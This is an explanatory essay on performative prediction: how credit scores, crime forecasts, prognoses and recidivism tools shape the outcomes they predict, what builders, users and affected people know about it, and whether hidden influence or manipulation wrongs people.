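# Who Needs to Know That an AI System Is Shaping Its Target

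## How a model changes its target, and what there is to know about it

Performativity is the effect that a model or a prediction has on its own target, the thing its builders want it to predict, measure or describe. A weather forecast has almost no effect on the weather. Predictions about people partly shape the outcome, because people change their plans when they hear them, and banks, hospitals and schools act on them. Economists and sociologists have discussed this effect for about a century. It became a practical problem for computer scientists more recently, because machine-learning models now score individual borrowers, patients and students, and somebody usually acts on the scores.

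Credit scoring is the standard example. A lender uses a statistical model to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, or fail to repay. If the model places her in a high-risk group, the lender charges her a higher interest rate to cover the losses it expects from that group. The higher monthly payments leave her with less in reserve after a bad month, so she is more likely to default than she would have been at a lower rate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, begins with this case. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023), had already complained that scores can end up "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate".

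Refusing the loan can also affect the outcome the lender is trying to predict. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on how to detect such effects, points out that an applicant who gets no loan may be more likely to go bankrupt within the period the prediction covers. A cheap loan, an expensive loan and a refusal may each carry a different chance of insolvency, and the lender uses the score to help decide which of them the applicant gets.

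The philosopher J. L. Austin used "performative" for utterances that do something, such as placing a bet, and later writers extended the word in several directions. Ortmann, in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, distinguishes "generic" performativity, where a scientific statement has any downstream effect at all, from "reflexive" performativity, where the statement affects the thing it is about and becomes more or less accurate as a result. Reclassifying Pluto was performative only in the generic sense, because it didn't change Pluto. Only the reflexive kind matters here. A low credit score that embarrasses a borrower affects her, but it is reflexively performative only if it also changes her chance of default.

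### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example of a bank run, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals bankrupt the bank. *Reactivity in the human sciences* (Marchionni, Zahle and Godman, 2024) reports that Merton required the prophecy to be false at the start and to come true through the behaviour it provokes.

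A credit score fits that definition badly because it is a probability, and a borrower in the high-risk group might have defaulted at the lower rate too. King and Mertens define a self-fulfilling prediction more loosely, roughly as one that brings about its own truth. This report uses a similar definition, in which a prediction is self-fulfilling if the predicted outcome happens because of how somebody used the prediction. Deciding whether a credit score was self-fulfilling then means comparing what the borrower did with what she would have done at the lower rate. Nobody observes both for the same borrower and the same loan, which is a large part of why the effect is easy to miss.

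A self-defeating prediction is one whose use prevents the outcome. For example, epidemiologists forecast a large outbreak, people stay at home, and the outbreak stays small. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models to show how similar self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions can be. One model estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital. A high estimate triggers follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The other estimates the chance of death. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and offer supportive care instead, and the patient dies. Both models forecast a bad outcome, and the difference lies in how clinicians respond. Performativity is therefore not in itself a defect, since a readmission model whose warnings keep failing to come true may be working as the hospital intended.

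A forecaster who knows about the effect doesn't automatically escape it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that once a forecast of the business cycle becomes public, firms adjust their production, which makes the forecast wrong. A corrected forecast doesn't help, because firms will adjust to that one and to any later correction. Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, retells the argument as one source of the long-standing suspicion that performativity is a threat to science. He disagrees with that suspicion and argues that people should worry instead about science having more influence than its quality warrants.

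His account also explains why the size of the effect varies. A private person's prediction that a bank will collapse tomorrow does nothing. The same prediction from a well-known economic institute, repeated on the news, might cause a run on the bank. Van Basshuysen calls the difference performative power and traces it to how many people a prediction reaches, whether they accept it, and how much it matters to them.

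Sometimes a model has no effect on its target even where everyone would expect one. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a study by Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe of an early-warning system in Wisconsin's public schools. Such a system is meant to help the students it flags, so if it works, its warnings should not come true. The risk scores were highly accurate, but their feedback strength, which is how much the target moves when the prediction moves by one unit, was indistinguishable from zero. High accuracy therefore reveals very little about whether a model changes its target, since a model can be accurate while changing nothing or because it changed a great deal.

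### Two routes from prediction to outcome

A prediction can change its target when the people it concerns learn of it and respond, or when someone else acts on it. Only the first route requires the people concerned to know about the prediction.

Merton's bank run takes the direct route, because a rumour that a bank will fail can bring it down only if depositors hear it. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that scientific classifications could similarly change the people they describe. As Marchionni and colleagues read him, the change works through the awareness of the person classified or of the community around her, so even here her family or her doctor may be the one who knows. People can also respond by trying to shift the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates his symptoms at the discharge interview because he knows that high-risk patients get extra follow-up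 care.

The higher interest rate comes about by the mediated route. The lender reads the score and sets the rate, so the borrower's payments can rise even if she has never heard of credit scoring. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the mathematical literature, gives a school example with the same structure. A model predicts which students will fail to graduate, the school gives those students extra help, and graduation then depends on both their past record and the help. The prediction doesn't change a student's past record, and it affects graduation only through what the staff do in response to the model's output for that student. The survey adds that car navigation does not straightforwardly fit this pattern, presumably because each driver's travel time also depends on the routes given to other drivers.

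Van Basshuysen reports a distinction of this sort from the philosopher Francesco Guala, who called performativity "genuine" when the effects arise directly from spontaneous changes in behaviour and "spurious" when they pass through institutional design or policy. "Direct" and "mediated" are better terms, since "spurious" wrongly suggests that effects that work through a default aren't real.

Guala thought that in economics one can hardly observe these routes separately, and van Basshuysen believes this holds elsewhere too. For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic people began to keep their distance before government orders took effect, and the orders then reinforced this behavior. Credit scoring also combines the routes. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of research on performative power, applicants present themselves strategically to try to get a better score, while the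 score directly changes their finances. A borrower may therefore know enough to game the score without knowing that a bad score makes her more likely to default.

On the direct route, a prediction that stays secret has no influence, though, as Karl Popper observed, other people may work out the same prediction and publish it. On the mediated route, secrecy hides the influence from the affected person without weakening it. For example, a lender that hides its scores from borrowers still uses those scores to decide what to charge them.

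### Who may know what

Three groups of people may or may not know that a system is shaping its target. Builders design, train and test the system. Users act on its outputs. Affected people are those whose behaviour, beliefs or circumstances it changes, whether or not they use it. In the credit case, the builder may be a scoring company, the user is the lender, and the affected people are the borrower and any children who depend on the income left after loan repayments. One organisation or person can fill two of these roles. A bank that trains its own model is both builder and user, and somebody who asks a chatbot for advice is both a user and an affected person.

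How much each of them may know varies. The ordering below is a working scale for distinguishing cases, and it does not come from any of the works cited here.

| What a person may know | In the credit example |
| --- | --- |
| That the system exists | Companies use models to score borrowers |
| That someone uses it in this case | This lender scored this application |
| What the output was | The score put the applicant in the high-risk group |
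| That the system changes its target | A bad score makes default more likely |
| How, and by how much | The score raises the rate, the rate raises the payments, and the chance of default rises by some definite amount |
| What the others know | Whether the lender, the scoring company and other borrowers understand any of this |

People can skip rows of the scale. A journalist, for example, may know that credit scores in general push some people into default without having seen a single score. But the difference between the third row and the fourth is important, because awareness of influence begins at the fourth, and a person can stay at the third for years.

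A borrower who checks her credit score every month knows that the scoring system exists, that her lender uses it, and what her score is. She may even know that her interest rate depends on it. But she thinks the score only measures her finances, as a thermometer measures a fever. When she misses payments two years later, she concludes that the score was right about her. It may have been, but the expensive loan may also have made the difference, and nothing she has seen, including the score itself, helps her tell which.

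The lender can be in the same position even though it knows every score and every rate it has charged. If it assumes that the rate doesn't affect whether people repay, it too stops at the third row. The scoring company may have got further and know that the rate affects default, but not by how much.

The lender and the borrower differ, though, in what they could find out. A lender with thousands of customers can vary its rates and compare the results, or analyse its records with statistical tests for performative effects like those that Mendler-Dünner and others at the Max Planck Institute developed. The borrower has only one loan and one outcome. The effect is a hidden influence on her because she does not know of it and could not easily discover it, even when the lender has never tried to conceal anything.

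People can also credit a system with influence it doesn't have. Anyone who thought that Wisconsin's warnings were rescuing students was mistaken. Whoever claims to know that a system changes its target therefore needs evidence of the change, not just a plausible mechanism.

The table's last row is included because people act on what they think others know. A depositor who is certain her bank is sound still has a reason to withdraw her money if she expects other depositors to panic. In lending, the danger is more ordinary. The scoring company assumes that lenders watch for the effects of their own pricing, while the lenders assume that the company's model already accounts for those effects. Both can go on believing this for a long time.

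### What may depend on it

Research on performative prediction began with the optimisation problem of how to train a model when the data shift in response to it. Ethical work came later and there is less of it. In a 2024 survey of the wider field of people's reactions to science, Marchionni and colleagues found that the debate on its ethics had only recently emerged. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that researchers on algorithmic fairness have given bias and discrimination a great deal of attention and performative prediction very little. In their abstract, they assign new responsibilities to developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers, but do not ask what the people affected by the predictions know. The same three philosophers published a companion paper, *When Predictions are More Than Predictions*, that year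 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Fybish and Susnjak describe their own work as an overview that highlights the ethical challenges and calls for coordinated research.

Duties for builders and users assume that they are somewhat aware of the effect, because people cannot manage an effect they have not noticed. Whether the people affected also need to be aware of it is a separate issue, which involves three easily confused questions.

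One question is whether ignorance of a model's influence hides its errors from the people who rely on it. Another is whether that ignorance wrongs anyone and, if so, whether the wrong lies in the concealment or in the harm that comes with it. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, hold that predictions used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as public reasons, which are reasons that people can broadly accept as a plausible basis for action and debate. That standard looks hard to meet if the public does not know what the predictions do.

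The remaining question is whether people who are unaware of an influence lose the power to resist or challenge it. They could resist by changing their own response so that the influence fails or weakens, or challenge it by demanding reasons, correction or an end to it from those responsible. The answer need not match the answers to the other questions. A lender might measure the effect of its rates precisely, correct its model, and still owe the borrower an explanation. A borrower who understood the whole mechanism might still have no other lender to go to.

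## What goes wrong when builders and users do not know

A lender that thinks its interest rates do not affect repayment will test its credit model by comparing scores with defaults. If the high rates push some borrowers into default, the model will look better than it is, and the lender will see no reason to investigate. King and Mertens built their account of self-fulfilling predictions around cases like this. They asked what is wrong with such predictions besides the harm that critics usually object to, and most of their answer concerns things that builders and users fail to notice.

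### Four conditions for self-fulfilment

On their account, somebody must treat the prediction as credible, somebody must use it, the system it describes must respond to that use, and the predicted outcome must occur as a result.

King and Mertens call the reasons people find a prediction credible its "credentials", and these need not include any evidence. A police captain may trust a crime forecast because the vendor has a good reputation, or because it is the only forecast she has. King and Mertens call using a prediction "employment". This includes obvious actions, such as setting an interest rate, but also a teacher merely coming to expect good work from a pupil because of a prediction about him.

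Sensitivity can be substantive or interpretive. A teacher who expects a lot of a pupil may give him harder exercises, and the pupil may learn more from them. This sensitivity is substantive because the pupil himself changes. If the teacher only marks his essays more generously, the sensitivity is interpretive because his marks go up but his ability stays the same. The room for interpretive sensitivity depends on how the builders define the target. A teacher can be generous when judging whether an essay is a "success", but hardly when counting correct answers on a multiple-choice test.

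A prediction can meet the condition about the outcome by causing it, even if the final result would have been the same without the prediction. King and Mertens compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started a similar one. The bonfire still caused the fire. Similarly, a borrower may default in March because of her high payments, although she was about to lose her job and would have defaulted by June even on a cheap loan. King and Mertens call this kind of prediction "operative", and one that reverses the outcome "transformative".

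### Whether ignorance belongs in the definition

None of these conditions mentions what anybody knows. Earlier philosophers did not always keep knowledge out of the definition so cleanly.

In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck published a paper on "reflexive predictions", which affect their own truth. His example was an agricultural economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe him and put their land to other uses, so the glut never arrives. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, reports that Buck's classification depended on an unstated distinction between the normal conditions for making a prediction and abnormal or "perturbed" ones.

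The meaning of "abnormal" determines whether the definition depends on the economist's own expectations. If "abnormal" means unusual for the wheat market, his expectations don't matter. But if it includes anything he didn't expect, his forecast stops being reflexive as soon as he learns how farmers react, even though they keep reacting the same way. This would be a bad definition for studying whether awareness solves the problem, because awareness would solve it by definition.

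George Romanos replied in 1973 with a simpler account, which Lowe describes as the consensus until recently in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (2018). On this account, a prediction is reflexive if the way people formulate or spread it helps cause it to come out true or false. Buck had treated publication as essential. King and Mertens think Romanos argued persuasively against this restriction, and their own definition covers a credit score that the borrower never sees.

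Yet Romanos brought knowledge back in when he spelled out the causal claim. He said that a prediction fulfils itself if and only if some well-accepted or likely theory implies that spreading the prediction is enough to bring about the event. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, objects that this confuses a prediction's being reflexive with somebody's knowing that it is. Kopec seems right, since an expensive loan can ruin a borrower before any economist has a theory of how. In 2009 the sociologist Michael Biggs went further than Romanos and defined self-fulfilling predictions as requiring mistakes about the prediction's influence. King and Mertens leave such mistakes out of their definition, so they can ask what difference the mistakes make.

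### The process mistake

The usual mistake, which has been called the process mistake, is to treat something as independent of one's own activity when that activity influences it. A lender makes this mistake by assuming that a borrower's risk was settled before she applied. Police officers make it by assuming that the recorded crime rate doesn't depend on where they patrol. In the Oak School experiment of 1968, researchers deliberately led teachers to make it.

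People who make this mistake will struggle to justify the outcomes they cause. King and Mertens use the philosopher Angela Smith's idea of answerability, on which a person is answerable for an outcome if it makes sense to ask her why she brought it about. Suppose the borrower defaults and asks the scoring company and the lender why they caused it. The scoring company replies that it only estimated her risk, and the lender replies that it only charged a rate to match. Both replies are sincere, but neither gives a reason for causing the default, because neither organisation thinks it did so.

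Many institutions have this trouble because so many people contribute to each result that nobody is clearly responsible. King and Mertens think the process mistake is a separate problem. A bank that trained its own model and set its own rates could give both replies itself. King and Mertens doubt that it is entirely reasonable to demand a justification from people in this position, and recommend working to become more aware, as people do with unconscious biases. But a lender that didn't know can still be asked why it never checked.

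Some firms organise their work in ways that make checking less likely. King and Mertens quote advice from the *Harvard Business Review* to "separate the statistics experts and software developers from the managers" who use the results. The article's example is an industrial company that kept running short of staff. A small group of analysts modelled workforce availability from holidays, absences and labour contracts, and managers saw a simple screen showing projected needs and necessary actions. If the managers responded to a forecast of absences by giving everyone else overtime, and some of the tired workers then called in sick, the forecast would look accurate to the analysts and useful to the managers. Neither group would have an obvious reason to check whether the forecast had helped cause the absences.

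### Three police captains

In King and Mertens's main example, three captains in the same city receive forecasts from software that predicts where crime will be high. Nobody knows that an update has introduced a bug that makes the predicted hotspots essentially random.

Captain Deployment sends extra patrols to the hotspots. Captain Rotation thinks hotspot duty is hard work, so she shares it more evenly among her officers but keeps patrol levels the same in every area. Captain Avoidance wants to reduce her officers' stress, so she sends them away from the hotspots. Officers record more offences where there are more officers, even if the residents behave as before. King and Mertens give no figures. As an illustration, suppose every area records ten offences a month under normal patrols, fifteen under heavy patrols and five under light ones.

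| Captain | Patrols in predicted hotspots | Offences recorded per hotspot | Offences recorded per other area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment | Heavy | 15 | 10 |
| Rotation | Normal | 10 | 10 |
| Avoidance | Light | 5 | 10 |

After a month, Captain Deployment finds more crime in the hotspots, as the software predicted, and is pleased with it. Captain Rotation finds no difference, and Captain Avoidance finds the opposite of what she expected. Both have received an error signal, a visible mismatch between prediction and outcome that prompts someone to look for a fault. They may complain to the data scientists or stop using the forecasts. Captain Deployment has no reason to complain, and nobody asks her to justify the extra arrests.

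Captain Avoidance's error signal is less informative than it looks, though. Even if the bug had never occurred and the hotspots really had somewhat more crime, her light patrols could still have recorded less crime there than elsewhere. She can infer from the mismatch that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies with the software or with her own use of it. Only Captain Rotation's month is a fair test of the software, and only because of how she happened to use it.

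Kopec's work makes it possible to say how much evidence Captain Deployment has lost. He uses the likelihood ratio, a standard measure of how strongly an observation O supports a hypothesis H:

Pr(O | H) / Pr(O | not-H)

The top line is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom line is its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the observation is not evidence either way. If announcing a prediction guarantees that it comes true, both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio. In Captain Deployment's case, the hypothesis is that the software finds real hotspots. The more likely her patrols were to produce a high count wherever they went, the closer her ratio is to 1.

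Usually a prediction makes its outcome more likely without guaranteeing it, and its effect on the evidence is then harder to guess. Kopec imagines an election with three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a coin between candidates X and Y. An analyst believes that A will vote for X, and therefore predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 if she is right about A and 1/4 if she is wrong, so a win for X has a likelihood ratio of 3. If she announces her prediction and persuades B to vote for X, X is certain to win if she is right about A and has an even chance if she is wrong, so the ratio falls to 2. In Kopec's other two scenarios, the voters react differently. The ratio rises to 4 in one and falls to 3/4 in the other, where X's victory is therefore evidence against the analyst's belief about A.

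If the analyst doesn't know that she influenced B, she will treat the result as better evidence than it is, because she won't know to use the right ratio. Likewise, if Captain Deployment realised what her patrols were doing, she would stop counting the month as a success for the software, but she still wouldn't know whether the software worked.

A prediction can also reduce its own error without coming true. Lowe discusses experiments, published by Marwell and Ames in 1981, that tested the theory that people will contribute nothing to a public good if they can benefit from other people's contributions. Most groups contributed between 40 and 60 per cent of their resources, while economics graduate students contributed about 20 per cent. Later researchers have disagreed about whether studying economics makes people selfish or selfish people choose economics. Lowe imagines a simplified case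 in which hearing the prediction makes people contribute less. The theory is then wrong by about 50 percentage points for people who have not heard it and by only 20 for people who have. Someone who tested it only on economists would see only the smaller error.

People may build on an inflated record. King and Mertens call it a retrospective process mistake to treat earlier successes as independent support for new predictions when using the earlier predictions helped produce those successes. Captain Deployment makes this mistake if she trusts the software more each month and sends still more officers to the areas it flags. The data scientists make it if they retrain the software on her arrest records. Retraining changes the forecasts themselves, not just how she uses them, so it could spread the distortion to captains who had avoided it.

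King and Mertens accept that Captain Deployment should have known better, since anyone can see that officers record more crime where there are more officers. They worry about complicated systems whose mechanism nobody understands. The builders' only check on such a system is to compare its predictions with outcomes, and they can do this carefully and still miss the mistake.

### Whether everyone can know

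Some people may want a prediction to fulfil itself. A devious captain, for example, could order especially vigilant patrols in the predicted hotspots so that the forecasts come true. King and Mertens argue that she needs others not to know what she is doing. If the whole department understood that the "forecast" was merely a means of raising the figures in certain districts, it would function as a plan to change the world rather than a prediction meant to fit it. King and Mertens conclude that a fully aware group cannot deliberately enact a genuine self-fulfilling prediction, and that anyone who enacts one intentionally depends on other people being "confused or oblivious about it".

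This is convincing for a police department with a common purpose, but less so for people who know all the relevant facts and have separate interests. Suppose a famous financier wants a bank to fail and announces that it will fail tomorrow. The depositors know that the bank is sound and what he is trying to do, and they know that the others know it too. As in any run on a sound bank, each of them may still withdraw her money for fear that the others will. If they do and the bank fails, the financier has brought this about intentionally without confusing anyone. No depositor wished to ruin the bank, and his announcement still worked as a prediction for each of them because she relied on it for information about what the others would do.

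King and Mertens could correctly reply that the depositors as a group did not deliberately enact anything, and they set bank runs aside as "collective" cases that a fuller account would have to cover. But the financier acted deliberately and did not need anyone's ignorance, so their claim that such a person always needs it is too strong.

Predictions can also stay accurate when the predictor has no such scheme and everyone knows about the effect. Economists have shown that a forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions and publish a forecast that still comes true. Buck's economist might find a wheat price that farmers will get if they believe the forecast and plant accordingly. The farmers can know exactly how this works and keep using the forecast, since it is a good guide to what they will be paid. If there is only one such price, the economist has little choice about what to publish,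 but if there are several, he can reasonably be asked why he chose the one he did.

### The coma patient

King and Mertens discuss a medical example in which an error could still go undetected even though everyone involved understands the prediction's influence. Doctors run neurological tests on a comatose patient and predict a "poor outcome", which could mean death or a severe disorder of consciousness. Based on this prognosis and the patient's interests, they withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

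Nobody has made a procedural mistake. The doctors know that if the prognosis is poor, they will withdraw treatment and the patient will die. They do not want a poor outcome, and are trying to spare her the worst ones. If her family asks why she died when she did, the doctors can explain the prognosis and the decision, and the family can dispute either.

But if the prognosis was wrong and she would have recovered, her death looks exactly like the death of a patient whose prognosis was right. The same is true of the next hundred patients if the doctors withdraw treatment from all of them. A patient whose life support is withdrawn will almost certainly die whether the test is good or bad, so in Kopec's terms the likelihood ratio is close to 1. King and Mertens point out that a record without visible errors is then no evidence of the test's quality. If the doctors still grow more confident in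 the test, they have made a retrospective process mistake, even though they understood in each case what withdrawal would do.

In a 2022 paper, Mertens and colleagues, including King, warned against nonchalance about operative predictions, which bring about an outcome that would have happened regardless. The warning matters for coma patients in particular because the belief that they would have died or remained unconscious anyway is the prognosis itself. A doctor who uses that belief to dismiss concern about the prediction's effects is assuming that the test was right, which is still in question.

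Awareness therefore solves only part of the problem. Doctors who understand the test's influence can take responsibility for it and refuse to count the deaths as evidence that the test is accurate. But they still cannot observe how these patients would have done on continued life support.

### Risk scores and prison

Criminal courts often do not know that using a risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, can affect whether the defendant does. They also often cannot observe what the defendant would have done under a different sentence. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) illustrates this with the invented case of Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record whom the police arrest for possessing drugs with intent to distribute. The tool rates him as high-risk, so the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. A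 cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he shoots a man who is said to owe the gang money. The tool's prediction came true, but Terrell would not have shot the man if the judge had given him probation.

For this to happen in reality, scores must affect sentences and prison must make people more likely to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue for both claims. Courts in the United States commonly receive risk scores in the reports they read before sentencing, and several states have written risk assessment into their sentencing guidelines. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, a Wisconsin court referred to the defendant's score on a tool called COMPAS when it refused him probation. To support the claim that prison increases reoffending, the two philosophers cite studies that compare defendants who went to prison with otherwise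 similar defendants who received suspended sentences or community service. They report similar effects from short periods of detention before trial. People in prison may lose their homes, jobs and family ties, and they meet other criminals.

The evidence for the second step is harder to interpret than the evidence for the first. Judges may imprison defendants whom they have good reason to consider dangerous, and those reasons may not appear in the records researchers use. The former prisoners would then reoffend more often even if prison had no effect on them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call their argument a proof of concept and do not claim to have found a real Terrell.

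Builders usually validate these tools by checking the scores against records of who later reoffended. To explain why this check can miss the loop, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that courts have been especially likely to imprison people with blue hair. Hair colour has no effect on crime. But if prison increases reoffending, blue-haired defendants will reoffend more often than others, and a developer will find in the records that blue hair is a good predictor. Her tool may then recommend more prison for people with blue hair, which keeps the correlation going.

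One way to detect this is to compare defendants who received the same type of sentence. Among people who all went to prison, or who all received probation, those with blue hair should reoffend no more than the rest. Membership of a violent white supremacist organisation, by contrast, would predict reoffending within each group, because members may go back to their old associates after any sentence. The philosophers admit that this test is crude and that better methods exist. It could also mislead a developer if judges imprison only the most dangerous blue-haired defendants.

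Some builders have long known of the gap. John Copas and Peter Marshall, who published a British reconviction score in 1998, acknowledged that it "does not condition on the sentence given", so it does not account for any effect the sentence has. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, says the British score strongly influenced the development of its tool. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen found no comment from Equivant on whether COMPAS deals with the problem, and in 2023 they knew of no risk assessment tool that did. Copas and Marshall were at least aware that sentences might influence their target, but nobody had an estimate of how much.

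Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call their remedy "explainability-in-context". Researchers on explainable AI usually ask how a model arrives at its output, for example which facts about a defendant it uses and how heavily it weighs them. Explainability-in-context also requires explaining where the model's data came from, how judges respond to its scores, and how those responses affect defendants. In practice, a tool should make at least two predictions for each defendant, one assuming he goes to prison and another assuming he receives a different sentence.

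Suppose a defendant's chance of reoffending is 40 per cent after prison and 25 per cent after probation. A judge who sees only the first figure may take it as a reason to imprison him, although prison itself accounts for 15 of those percentage points. If she sees both figures, she can consider the effect of her sentence. If the two figures were the same, she would have some reason to think that the tool had found a risk that does not depend on the sentence.

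The two philosophers sometimes ask for something stricter, that only causes independent of the prediction should influence a risk score. The pair of predictions is the better proposal, because a judge choosing between prison and probation needs to know what effect each would have, and a score that excluded all effects of prison would omit this. The pair also lets her see when an influence is beneficial, as when a low score keeps someone out of prison and he stays out of trouble as a result.

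### What builders and users could find out

Builders can ask how a model is being used, even if they cannot foresee every use. King and Mertens partly accept that limit, since they think process mistakes become easier to make as an undertaking grows more complex and the uses of its predictions multiply. The data scientists in the policing example could have called the three captains and learned that each was patrolling the hotspots differently. Comparing the three precincts would then have shown that the forecasts came true only where the captain had sent extra patrols.

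When all users act the same way, someone has to create the comparison deliberately. A police department could keep normal patrols in some predicted hotspots, chosen at random. A lender could offer some of its high-risk applicants, also chosen at random, the rate it charges everyone else. If the model is right, the lender will lose money on them, but keeping the group small limits the loss. Switching the model off in alternate months is even simpler, though crime and unemployment change from month to month for many other reasons. King and Mertens regard controlled studies as a way to reveal self-fulfilling predictions, and say it is hardly an exaggeration that blinded randomised trials exist entirely to screen off such influences.

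Medicine has fewer options, because doctors can hardly keep patients on life support just to find out whether a prognosis was right. But a hospital can withhold the results of a new test from the treating doctors while researchers study how well it predicts, so that the results cannot affect the decision to withdraw treatment. The doctors then go without information that might have helped them, and the researchers still learn little from patients whose treatment the doctors end for other reasons.

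King and Mertens concede that people often need predictions before anyone can run a proper study. That is a reasonable excuse for a police department in its first month with new software, but a much weaker one after ten years, when the department has had many chances to run a study by leaving a few hotspots alone.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also consider the objection that their demands would make risk assessment tools too expensive to develop. They reply that they are not calling for a moratorium and do not require builders to meet the full standard before a court may use a tool. Judges who work without a tool also form opinions about who will reoffend, and those opinions can be self-fulfilling in the same way and are harder to study. This is a good reason to doubt that abandoning the tools would solve the problem. But the philosophers ask only for "sincere efforts" towards their standard,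 which leaves open how long a court may keep using a tool whose effects nobody has measured.

Builders and users also need each other's information. The scoring company has the statisticians, but the lender knows what rate it charged. If the lender stores that rate with the borrower's score and repayments, someone can look for the effect later, even if nobody suspects it now. Without the rate, the statisticians can't tell an expensive loan from a cheap one.

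## Whether hidden influence wrongs the people it changes

A lender that measured the effect of its own rates and corrected its model would no longer be making a process mistake, but it might still let the borrower sign for an expensive loan without telling her what it had found. Many people would say this wrongs her. But she also has an obvious complaint about the payments, so it is hard to tell how much of the wrong comes from not telling her.

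A more benign example separates the two complaints. Suppose a credit union finds that its members repay more reliably at lower interest rates. It uses its scores to identify members who are likely to struggle to repay, and charges them less without telling them. One of them pays off her loan, is proud of it, and never learns what the credit union did. She is better off by her own standards. If keeping people unaware is wrong in itself, the credit union has wronged her too.

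### Manipulation as hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give the best-known argument that hidden influence is wrong because it is hidden. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They also hold that manipulators act intentionally and typically exploit some weakness in how a person decides, such as a bias or a bad mood.

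Susser and colleagues start from the premise that people have an interest in making their own decisions for reasons they recognise as their own. Someone who persuades me gives me a reason, which I can reject. A robber with a gun leaves me no acceptable alternative to handing over my wallet, but I know why I am doing it. Persuasion and coercion both work through my conscious decision-making, whereas manipulation bypasses it. I believe I am acting on my own reasons, so I don't examine the influence or correct for it. They conclude that manipulation threatens a person's autonomy, and that she may have reason to resent this even if the manipulator steers her towards a good choice.

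One of their examples is a leaked Facebook document, which an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. The document described to advertisers how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook denied that it offered tools for targeting people by their emotional state. If an advertiser did reach a teenager at such a moment, she would see the advertisement but not know why it had appeared just then. She would probably think she simply wanted the product.

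The credit score fits this account only in part, because nobody has interfered with how the borrower decides about repaying. But she decided to accept the loan without knowing a fact that might have changed her mind. Her complaint is closer to that of someone who buys a house from a seller who knows about the damp and doesn't mention it. A recommendation system that steers a reader's tastes fits Susser and colleagues' account better, because it affects what the reader wants and chooses.

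### Open manipulation and harmless secrecy

People can also manipulate each other openly. Suppose a mother wants her adult son to come home for a holiday, and he has explained that he has to work. She sighs that there may not be many more holidays like this and says she will be fine eating by herself. He knows what she is doing, since she does it every year, and she knows he knows. He feels guilty anyway and buys the ticket. Most people would call this manipulative, although she has hidden nothing.

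Susser and colleagues could reply that the son doesn't know how strongly the guilt is affecting him. But people rarely know how strongly anything affects them, so this standard would make almost all influence hidden. Another possible reply is that the mother is pressuring her son rather than manipulating him. The words can be used that way, but her pressure would still seem wrong for much the same reason as manipulation, and concealment can't be that reason because she conceals nothing.

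Influence can also be hidden without being manipulative. A doctor may sit beside a patient instead of standing at the end of the bed, because she has found that patients then feel less rushed and describe their symptoms more fully. The patient doesn't notice this deliberate influence and couldn't easily discover it, but it would be strange to call it manipulation. Susser and colleagues could answer that the doctor exploited no weakness. That seems right, but then exploitation, and not secrecy alone, makes hidden influence objectionable.

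In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021), the philosopher Michael Klenk places the fault in carelessness rather than concealment. In his view, a manipulator wants someone to do, believe or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons there may be for doing so. The mother is manipulative because she would use the sigh whether or not her son had good reason to come home. The doctor isn't, because she sits down to help the patient say what matters to him.

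Klenk's view helps us think about automated systems. A company may train a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on its site. If it doesn't care whether the recommendations help readers see what is worth reading, it is careless in his sense, even if it publishes this aim in its annual report. But the view may be too broad. A father who distracts a screaming toddler with a toy is not trying to reveal reasons, nor is a comedian who warms up an audience. Klenk can accept that some manipulation is harmless, but he then needs something besides carelessness to explain why the rest is wrong.

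In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, concealment isn't essential to manipulation either. He thinks beliefs, desires and emotions have better and worse settings, and that to manipulate someone is to try to move her away from the settings the influencer himself considers right for her. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous when Iago knows there is nothing to be jealous about. A friend who sincerely believed Desdemona was unfaithful, and said so, would be mistaken but not manipulative. The guilt trip counts as manipulation if the mother thinks her son has no reason to feel guilty. If she thinks he should feel guilty, Noggle has to say she isn't manipulating him, which is less convincing.

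These definitions matter in practice because the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques. Concealment can also be wrong in itself, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering* examines attempts to improve how people think by reshaping their concepts instead of openly persuading them. The paper concludes that those people could reasonably feel that this violates their sovereignty over their own beliefs, however benevolent the aim. It treats this as a reason against the practice, but one that other considerations may outweigh.

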